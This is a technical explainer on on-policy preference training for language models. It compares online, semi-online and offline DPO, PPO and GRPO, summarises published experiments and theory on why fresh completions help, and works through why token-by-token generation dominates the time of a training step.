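# The costs of on-policy preference training: slow generation and over-optimisation of a learned reward

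## How preference training works and where its completions come from

Preference training adjusts a language model toward responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and usually after instruction tuning, where it learns to imitate sample answers to sample requests. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score responses no person has seen. An optimiser then shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses. For InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for later work, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation, according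 to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

That final stage needs responses to train on as well as prompts. Developers can collect a fixed set of responses before training starts, or they can have the model generate new ones as it trains. The strictest form of the second approach is on-policy training, in which every update uses responses generated by the current version of the model.

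### One on-policy step

Researchers call the model under training the policy, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a completion, one full response to a prompt, also called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in papers on training systems. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible completion $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.

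Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, provide a concrete case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges between users and ChatGPT. An on-policy update in a setup like theirs runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts.
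2. An inference engine, which is software for fast text generation, samples several completions for each prompt, one token after another. The sampling is random, so the completions differ.
3. The reward model takes in each prompt together with a completion and returns a single number.
4. The trainer works out from the scores which way to move the weights, and moves them a little.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

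Step 5 is necessary because the training software, which computes gradients, and the inference engine, which generates completions, each hold a copy of the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for inference. After each update, the inference engine's copy is out of date until the new weights arrive, and most of the design choices in this field concern how long to let it stay out of date.

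The task has a simpler structure than reinforcement learning for games or robots. A completion does not affect which prompt comes next, so each episode consists of one prompt and one completion, and usually receives a single score.

### Fitting the reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each completion has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for completion $y$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

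$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number. They then adjust it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

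$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen completion scores 2 higher than the rejected one and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower, so confident mistakes influence the fit most. Lambert reports that developers mostly make a single pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The scores also depend on which comparisons the reward model was trained on. For example, completions cut off mid-sentence by a length limit fall outside what the model was trained to score, so their scores become unpredictable. Lambert's remedy is to score only the completions that end properly and penalise the rest.

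### The objective, and the penalty for moving away

An optimiser with nothing but the score to go by could change the policy beyond recognition. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

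The first term is the average reward of completions that the policy generates. The second is a weight $\beta$, which the developer sets, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. To estimate the divergence, the trainer samples completions from the policy and averages the difference between each one's log probability under the policy and under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and about 0.69 nats when the policy makes its typical completions twice as likely as the reference model does.

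The measure penalises a policy heavily for putting probability on text that the reference model would almost never produce, but much less for dropping some of the text that the reference model does produce.

The objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x, y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. The ideal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward reward. $\beta$ sets the steepness of the tilt. Take two completions that the reference model produces equally often, with scores half a point apart. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy produces the better one about 1.6 times as often as the other; at $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 148. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, since it sums over every possible completion, so practical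 methods have to approach the solution by other routes.

### From scores to weight changes

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all raise the probability of completions that score above a baseline and lower the probability of those that score below it. They differ mainly in how they compute the baseline.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Once that ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction, PPO stops rewarding further movement that way. This clipping lets a trainer take more than one update on the same batch of completions, and one to four is common.

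RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, needs no such network. It samples several completions per prompt and compares each one's score with a baseline, the average score of the others. If four completions score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the whole group's average reward (3 in the same example) from each completion's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping but drops the extra network.

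DPO, or direct preference optimisation, takes a different route. Let $h_\pi(x, y)$ be the logarithm of the factor by which a policy $\pi$ makes a completion more likely than the reference model does:

$$h_\pi(x, y) = \log\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Rearranging the exact solution above then expresses the reward through the ideal policy:

$$r_\phi(x, y) = \beta\,\big[h_{\pi^*}(x, y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

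The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two completions for the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. Substituting it in gives a loss on pairs with no separate reward model anywhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_c) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_r)\big]\Big).$$

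The loss falls when the policy favours the chosen completion over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did. It depends only on this margin, so it can fall even when both completions become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens during training, with the rejected completion's probability dropping further, and that the lost probability may go to text that appears in no pair.

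The DPO loss does not depend on who generated the two completions, which made the method popular for training on fixed datasets. The same property makes an online version easy to build. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled a group of completions from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest-scoring one as $y_c$ and the lowest-scoring one as $y_r$. If four completions score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the pair is the 6 and the 1, and the other two go unused. Online DPO therefore brings back the reward model that DPO had removed, but uses it to label pairs. For maths problems, where a program could check the answer, they paired a random correct completion with a random incorrect one and skipped any prompt whose completions were all correct or all incorrect.

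### Online, on-policy and synchronous

The literature uses several overlapping words for where completions come from and when. Three separate questions lie underneath.

Offline training uses a dataset of completions that developers collected before training began. Online training adds completions from the policy, or from a recent version of it, to the dataset during training.

An update is on-policy if its completions come from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *BPO* that online training is on-policy only when the completions always come from the current policy. If the generator receives new weights every ten updates, training is online throughout, but only the first update after each refresh is on-policy. By the tenth update, the completions come from a version of the policy that is nine updates old, and this gap is called the staleness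 of the data.

A synchronous system alternates between generating completions and updating the model's weights, while an asynchronous system does both at the same time on different processors. In an asynchronous system, the weights therefore change during generation, and the completions are at least slightly stale by the time training uses them. A synchronous system can also be off-policy, for instance if it generates ten batches before training on them in order.

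Writers use "on-policy" loosely enough to mislead readers. Lambert contrasts on-policy execution with asynchronous systems, which treats two of these questions as one. He also describes the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, as "on-policy", meaning that some of the completions came from the model the developers were about to tune. They collected those pairs before the preference stage began, so by the definitions above this was offline training. Training cannot be exactly on-policy in any case, because the inference engine and the training software do their arithmetic differently and produce slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

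### One scale for the methods

Lanchantin and colleagues place the main methods on a single scale, the synchronisation interval $s$, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the generator.

| Method | Synchronisation interval $s$ | Source of the completions |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | $\infty$ | a fixed set from before training |
| Iterative DPO | a full pass through the dataset | the policy at the end of the previous pass |
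| Semi-online DPO | 5, 10 or 100 in their experiments | a version up to $s - 1$ updates old |
| PPO | usually a few updates | the current policy or one a few updates old |
| Online DPO | 1 | the current policy |

They also ran GRPO at $s = 1$, because they considered the theory behind its off-policy use unsettled. They call training "semi-online" when $s$ is above 1 but far shorter than the whole run. The upper end of that range depends on the size of the dataset. Their 1,000 WildChat prompts lasted only about 32 updates, so an interval of 32 there already amounts to iterative DPO.

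Xu and colleagues instead count how many times, $F$, they collect and label new completions during a run of $T$ updates, so the interval between collections is $T/F$ updates. Training is offline when $F = 1$ and on-policy when $F = T$. Their summarisation runs lasted 625 updates, so $F = 2$ means collecting roughly every 312 updates. They count that as online, though it is much closer to iterative DPO than to on-policy training.

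The scale counts updates but ignores their size, and ten large updates move a policy further than ten small ones. At the offline end, it does not distinguish completions from the policy's own starting point from completions by unrelated models, though both are used in practice. Preference training for Olmo 3, another open model, used chosen completions from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a tiny Qwen model. The scale also ignores changes to the reference model. DPO's original form freezes this model, but Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed it together with the generator in some of their runs, and Xu and colleagues argue that it should always be the version that generated the data.

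Moving down the table toward $s = 1$ has two drawbacks. The first is slower training, because an update cannot start until the policy has finished generating the text for it, and the training hardware sits idle unless the developer finds another use for it. The second is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and on-policy training uses that approximation at every step to update the policy on the completions it has come to favour.

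## What fresh completions buy

Developers accept slower training and the risk of over-optimisation because models trained on their own recent completions tend to perform better than models trained on a fixed set of completions. This claim is hard to test because online and offline methods usually differ in their loss functions as well as their data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss and starting model for both kinds of training and changed only the source of the completions.

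### The gap at equal divergence

The policies were T5 models with 770 million weights, small even for 2024. A preference model with 11 billion weights, the gold model, stood in for human judgement. Tang and colleagues trained it on human comparisons from four public datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness, and Chatbot Arena chats), then used it to relabel every pair. Offline runs trained the policy directly on the relabelled pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, the proxy, which then labelled completions that the policy generated during training. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin between the chosen and rejected completions toward a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a wider margin.

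They measured quality as the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's completion to one from a strong fixed baseline, and they compared runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model. In both kinds of run, quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online runs generally scored higher at a given divergence, and their peaks were higher on all four datasets, especially summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the offline runs had a sweep of learning rates, penalties and run lengths while the online runs kept a single setting. But comparing runs at equal divergence leaves out the computing that online runs spend on generation and on the proxy.

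The online runs used no new judgements from the gold model. The proxy was trained only on the pairs that the offline policy also trained on, so the gain had to come from how training used the existing judgements. This makes the result more surprising than it would be in most reinforcement learning, where an agent gets new information by acting in its environment.

Online runs may benefit from seeing a wider range of text. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this repeats the online run because the data and starting point are the same. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets, even though it saw the same text with the same labels. The likely exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on shuffled data came close to the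 online result.

Poor completions in the fixed datasets do not seem to explain why offline training does worse. Tang and colleagues took the final policy from an online run, which had a very high win rate, sampled both sides of every pair from it, and had the gold model label the pairs. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with at least one completion from the starting model worked much better, even though that model's completions were worse.

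Both results make sense because a policy can widen the margin on text it would almost never write while its usual output stays the same. When the policy wrote the pair itself, changing the margin affects completions it is likely to produce. Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion weights. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly with size, and these models are small and old by current standards.

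### How fresh the completions need to be

Tang and colleagues found that performance held steady with a little shuffling but dropped with more. That suggests a policy can tolerate slightly stale completions. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this directly by varying the synchronisation interval $s$. Their offline completions came from the model they were training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training began, so the completions they compared differed in age rather than in which model wrote them.

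The experiment used two workloads. The first was about 260,000 maths problems with known answers, where a program checked each completion and $s$ was 1, 10, 100 or infinity. The second was open-ended requests. The policy trained for 1,500 updates on the 1,000 WildChat prompts, a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the completions, and $s$ was 1, 5, 10 or infinity.

The Math500 column gives accuracy on a set of maths problems for the policies trained on maths. The other columns are for the policies trained on WildChat. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. ArenaHard is a similar benchmark built from harder requests. Lanchantin and colleagues used GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o as judges.

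| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | not run | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
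| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(Readers who check these numbers against the original will find the column headings there out of order. The order here follows a later table in the same paper, which repeats the GPT-4o scores under the right names.)

On maths, the offline policy gained 6 points over the starting model, and the others gained between 10 and 12. Varying the interval between 1 and 100 made no detectable difference, given standard errors of a little over 1 point. Fresh completions may not account for all of the extra gain over offline training, because the online and semi-online DPO runs on maths also refreshed the reference model together with the generator, while the offline run kept it frozen. The WildChat runs kept the reference model frozen throughout, so they are a cleaner test of fresh completions.

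With the learned reward, the gain from leaving offline training is larger, but the case for semi-online training is weaker. On AlpacaEval with the GPT-4o judge, $s = 10$ recovers 93% of the distance between offline and fully online DPO. On ArenaHard with the same judge, it recovers only 39%, scoring 43.0 against 50.4 for fully online DPO, and the confidence intervals are far apart. With the GPT-4-1106 judge, the two policies score within a point of each other on ArenaHard. Lanchantin and colleagues summarise semi-online and online training as performing similarly, which is true of three of the four benchmark and judge combinations. They also found $s = 100$ too unstable to use with the learned reward at their settings, although the maths results alone would suggest that it does no harm.

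These scores also don't show that completions grew longer during the WildChat runs, or that the online policy lost maths accuracy. So a win rate of 83% partly measures judge models' preferences.

### Why fresher completions help

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why fresh completions help. Suppose the best kind of answer appears once in 1,000 samples from the starting model. A batch of 10,000 pairs then contains about 20 such answers, too few to teach the policy much about them. If a first round of training raises their frequency to one in ten, the next batch of the same size contains about 2,000. Each improvement in the policy makes the next batch more informative, whereas an offline learner has only the original 20.

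To make this precise, Kim and colleagues describe each completion by a list of numerical features $f(x, y)$ and consider policies of the form

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(w \cdot f(x, y)\big).$$

Training has to find $w^*$, the weights of the ideal policy. How much a batch of comparisons reveals depends on how widely the features vary among the sampled completions. Kim and colleagues summarise this in a coverage number $C$. If $C = 1$, samples from the current policy vary at least as much in every direction as samples from the ideal one. If $C = 1{,}000$, then in some direction they have only a thousandth of the variance. Write $C(\rho)$ for the worst coverage among policies within distance $\rho$ of $w^*$. After a round of training on $n$ fresh pairs, the new distance satisfies

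$$\rho_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A}{n}\, C(\rho_k),$$

where $A$ collects constants and logarithmic factors. If $n$ is large enough for the first round to bring the policy closer, then $C$ falls, the next round brings it closer still, and the distance shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by $n$. An offline learner keeps the coverage of the starting policy. In the worst case its squared error cannot fall faster than $C(R)/n$, where $R$ bounds the initial distance.

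If $R = 4$, $C(R) = 1{,}000$ and the target distance is 0.2, then, ignoring constants, the offline learner needs about $1{,}000/0.2^2 = 25{,}000$ comparisons, while the on-policy learner needs about $\ln(4/0.2) \approx 3$ rounds of 1,000 comparisons.

Three rounds involve far fewer refreshes than generating new completions at every update. In this analysis, the policy trains to convergence on each batch before generating the next, which is the iterative training described in the first section. The theorem therefore supports abandoning a single fixed dataset, but it gives no reason to prefer $s = 1$ to $s = 10$. The on-policy learner also still needs the first 1,000 comparisons. If the starting model almost never produces good answers, sampling from it is a slow way to find them.

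Kim and colleagues also assume that the labels follow the true preferences exactly. If the labels come from a learned reward model instead, then by the same argument training converges quickly to the policy that is optimal under that model, even where the model is wrong.

They draw a practical warning from the algebra too. Some methods replace the reference model with the latest policy after every round. Each perfectly solved round then tilts the policy toward reward again, and after $K$ rounds the result is

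$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(K\, r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, and with enough rounds the policy produces only the highest-scoring completion. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original reference model, or subtract the reward that the policy has already learned.

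Their account does not fit the shuffling experiment well. In the simplified model, the loss has a single minimum, so the order of the data cannot matter, and a shuffled copy of an online run should train a policy as well as the original. Completions from a policy that is already near the ideal should be the best data of all. Tang and colleagues found that neither prediction held for small T5 models trained with IPO. As policy size rose to 11 billion weights, however, shuffled online data closed much of the gap with online training on two of the three tasks they tested. Coverage may explain more of the online advantage in large models than in small ones, where the path that training takes also seems to matter.

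None of this explains how a reward model can help when it learns from the same preference pairs as offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proposes an explanation based on the gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. A reward model only has to recognise good answers, so it can learn to do this fairly well from a limited set of comparisons. On-policy training then searches among policies that score well under this simple reward model. Offline DPO has no separate reward model, so it must use the same comparisons to choose a good policy from a much larger set of candidates.

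The runs by Tang and colleagues predate this argument but are relevant to it. The proxy reached roughly 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while offline policies of the same size, used as classifiers through their DPO-style margins, peaked at about 70%. The proxy also judged completions from the online runs more accurately than either kind of policy did. One would expect these results if judging is easier to learn than generating, but the comparison is imperfect because the proxy read both completions side by side, while the policies had to score them separately.

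Among the offline runs, however, a policy's accuracy as a classifier had little relation to its win rate. Online policies wrote better completions than offline ones but classified the original pairs no better than chance. The benefit of the proxy seems to depend on using it to score the policy's current completions. Its accuracy on those completions declined as the policy moved away from the original data, so the training that improves the policy also makes the proxy's scores less reliable.

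### Models that learn more from other models' completions

The policies discussed so far could all produce reasonable answers before preference training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tried models of more varied ability and found that some did worse when trained on their own completions than on other models' completions. They trained each model with DPO for two rounds, taking the pairs in each round either from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of completions by various other models, or from the model itself. PairRM, a preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

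| Model | Start | Dataset, then dataset | Dataset, then own | Own, then dataset | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, instruction-tuned only | 8.1 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion weights | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Llama gained most from training on its own completions in both rounds. Zephyr gained most from training on the dataset first and then on its own completions, finishing 14 points higher than it did after two rounds on its own completions. Phi-2 did slightly better on the dataset throughout, but its scores barely changed, and differences of about a point at a win rate of 5% are weak evidence.

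Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A weak model rarely produces the kind of answer that the preference model rewards, so it learns little about good answers from comparisons among its own completions and first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it produces good answers some of the time, comparisons among its own completions become more useful. To separate variety from quality, they built a third set of pairs for Zephyr from Llama-3's completions, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, against 12.7 for UltraFeedback. For a Zephyr already trained on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, a second round of UltraFeedback added 3.0, and pairs of its own completions added 12.5.

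They also propose a test for when to switch that needs little compute. For each prompt, the preference model compares two completions from the policy with two from the dataset, in every cross pair. If the policy's completions win more than half the time, the test favours training on them. Llama started at 62%, Zephyr started at 40% and reached 66% after a round on the dataset, and Phi-2 stayed near 25%. Among these three models, the test failed only for the Zephyr that had trained first on its own completions, which scored 58% but still gained more from the dataset. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better on the dataset than on their own completions, though again at very low win rates.

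The finding fits the coverage argument better than the paper's title suggests. Kim and colleagues note that when another model supplies the completions, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's in the offline bound. Training on a varied dataset can therefore work better at first than training on a weak policy's own samples, and worse later. They also propose a sampler that draws half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed set designed before training, and prove that two rounds are then enough. Sun and colleagues generated new completions only once per round, so they compared a dataset with iterative training and never ran $s = 1$, which limits how far their result reaches. Their results favour the model's own completions by a wide margin when the model has already had substantial post-training, like the Llama models in both sets of experiments.

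Humanline, a method that Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh proposed in 2025, is a more radical challenge. Drawing on prospect theory, an account in behavioural economics of how people misjudge probabilities, they argue that on-policy sampling and the clipping in PPO and GRPO work well partly because they bring training closer to how people perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs. If so, a developer could build the same distortion into the loss and train on old data. The three researchers report that versions of DPO and GRPO modified in this way and trained offline matched their online counterparts on tasks with and without checkable answers.

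That is a strong claim, and it comes from the people who designed the method. It has some indirect support, because the need for fresh completions varies with the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model to imitate the better completion of each pair, training on shuffled online data, which had failed with IPO, matched online training over the range of divergence those runs covered. Generating that data still required online training.

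## Why generation slows a training step

Generating fresh completions is slow because a language model produces text one token at a time, whereas training can process every token of a finished completion at once. Generating a single completion can take tens of times as long as training on it. Batching recovers much of the lost time, but an on-policy update still has to wait for the slowest completion, which batching cannot speed up.

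### One token at a time

*ReaL* (2024), a paper on a training system for RLHF, divides generation into two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers, and produces the first new token. In decoding, the model takes in the latest token, produces the next one, and repeats until it produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. A completion of 1,024 tokens takes about 1,024 passes, which have to run in sequence because each token depends on the ones before it.

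Every pass uses all of the model's weights. The GPU, the processor that does the calculation, has to read them from its memory each time, since the chip itself has room for only a tiny fraction of them. Take a model with 8 billion weights, the size that Lanchantin and colleagues trained. In 16-bit precision each weight occupies 2 bytes, so the whole model occupies 16 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads its memory at about 3.35 TB per second. The time per token therefore cannot fall below

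$$\frac{16\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 4.8\ \text{ms},$$

and 1,024 tokens take about 5 seconds. This is the floor for ordinary decoding on one such GPU. Developers can lower it by splitting the model across several GPUs or by storing the weights in fewer bits, but real systems usually run above it because they have other data to read as well.

Each pass requires about two operations per weight, or 16 billion in total. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second at this precision, so the arithmetic takes about 0.016 ms. The GPU spends the remaining time, more than 99% of the pass, waiting for memory.

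An update avoids this problem because the trainer already has the whole completion. It can compute the probabilities of all 1,024 tokens in one forward pass and the gradient in one backward pass, so the GPU uses each weight it reads for 1,024 tokens instead of one. The two passes need about six operations per weight per token, or 49 trillion in total, which an H100 could finish in 0.05 seconds at peak speed. At a third of peak speed, the update takes 0.15 seconds, about a thirtieth of the generation time. Scoring is also fast because the reward model processes the finished completion in a single forward pass.

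### What batching speeds up

In practice, an inference engine decodes many completions at once, and each read of the weights produces one token for every completion in the batch. At the 4.8 ms floor, a GPU produces about 210 tokens per second when decoding one completion and could produce about 13,400 when decoding 64. Batching raises throughput, the total tokens per second, but doesn't make any single completion finish sooner. A 1,024-token completion still takes at least 5 seconds.

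Large batches slow each completion slightly. To avoid repeating work, the engine stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, which it reads on every pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. By the time 64 completions have reached 1,024 tokens, their caches occupy 8.6 GB, so each pass reads almost 25 GB, including the model's weights, and takes at least 7.3 ms.

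The caches also limit how many completions a GPU can generate at once. An 80 GB H100 that holds no model but the policy has room for about 480 completions of 1,024 tokens, but only about 30 of 16,384. Long completions therefore take longer to generate, both because they need more passes and because fewer of them can share each pass.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, give an example of the trade-off from their work on speeding up RLHF. One copy of the model was decoding 24 completions and produced 1,453 tokens per second. Another had a single completion left and produced 103. The busy copy had 14 times the throughput, although each of its completions advanced at only about 60 tokens per second. Moving five completions from the busy copy to the other one raised their combined throughput by 40%, from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second. The busy copy hardly slowed down, and the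 nearly empty one had plenty of unused capacity. (The figures appear to include speculative decoding, which can yield several tokens per pass, so they aren't directly comparable with the floor above.)

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, also found that GPUs had spare capacity during generation. On three types of Nvidia GPU, utilisation was below 40% while the policy was generating and higher during scoring and updating.

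### Waiting for the longest completion

A synchronous on-policy step cannot begin its update until the last completion in the batch has ended. Late completions, which engineers call stragglers, matter even for ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues measured response lengths in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models, and found a median of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373. At 4.8 ms per token, responses of those lengths take 1.8 and 6.6 seconds.

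Suppose a batch contains 128 completions with lengths drawn at random from this distribution. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 1,373 tokens is

$$1 - 0.95^{128} \approx 99.9\%.$$

Almost every step will therefore spend more than 6.6 seconds on generation, even though half of the completions finish within 1.8 seconds. A larger batch makes a very long completion even more likely.

A length limit caps the wait. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 2,048 tokens, or 9.8 seconds at the same speed. But the limit cuts some answers short, which makes their scores unreliable.

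A chat service can handle uneven lengths more easily because it can fill each free slot with another user's request. An on-policy step has a fixed number of completions to generate, and the engine can't start on the next step's prompts because the weights that should generate those completions don't exist yet. As the batch empties, more of the hardware sits idle.

The problem is much worse in reasoning training, where a model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *BatchGen*, examined response lengths for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. The 99th percentile was 3.8 times as long as the 95th, and the longest response was 9.2 times as long as the 95th. They also ran training steps with 256 completions spread over 16 GPUs. For 30% to 80% of the generation time, only eight or fewer completions were still running, each longer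 than 40,000 tokens, so there was at most one completion for every two GPUs.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, saw the same effect when they trained a model with 32 billion weights on maths problems, using 64 GPUs and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. In one step, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. The average completion also grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps, so hardware that is well balanced at the start of a run may be badly balanced by the end. Completions can also get longer during preference training, as they did in the WildChat runs.

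### The time of one step

A synchronous step consists of four phases, one after another. In symbols, following a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*,

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{generation}} + T_{\text{scoring}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{transfer}}.$$

Generation lasts until the slowest completion finishes. Scoring includes running the reward model and any other model that must read the completions before the update. The last term is the time needed to send the new weights to the inference engine.

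In an illustrative step of 100 seconds, generation takes 60 seconds, scoring 10, the update 25 and the transfer 5. Doubling the speed of generation shortens the step to $30 + 10 + 25 + 5 = 70$ seconds, which makes training 1.43 times as fast. If generation took no time, the step would still take 40 seconds, so speeding up generation alone could make this training at most 2.5 times as fast.

More generally, let $g$ be the share of the step that goes to generation and $k$ the factor by which generation speeds up. The whole step then speeds up by

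$$S = \frac{1}{1 - g + g/k}.$$

When generation takes 90% of a step's time ($g = 0.9$), doubling its speed makes the step 1.8 times as fast, and even much faster generation can't make the step more than 10 times as fast. A developer therefore needs to know $g$ before deciding whether faster generation is worth the effort.

The four terms do not show how much hardware sits idle, which depends on how the phases share GPUs. In many systems, all the phases take turns on the same GPUs, which *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes as the mainstream arrangement. Others reserve separate GPUs for separate phases. With the split that Lanchantin and colleagues used, 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, the illustrative step would leave the training GPUs idle for at least 60 seconds, wasting at least 1,920 of the step's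 4,000 GPU-seconds. Asynchronous systems use this time to train on stale completions.

The equation also covers only one step, and Gholipour and colleagues stress that the number of steps can change too. If a new method makes each step 20% shorter but needs 25% more steps to reach the same quality, it saves no time.

### Measured shares

Published values of $g$ range from about 50% to more than 95%. The table includes timings from *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model on maths problems with several reinforcement-learning methods.

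| Source | Workload | Time spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, response lengths from production traffic | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same prompts, longer responses | 58% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, four methods | 54–74% |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF with a reward model | over 68% |
| Xu, Xue and colleagues | reinforcement learning with very long responses | 60–80% |
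| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, code, limit of 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, maths, limit of 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | limit of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

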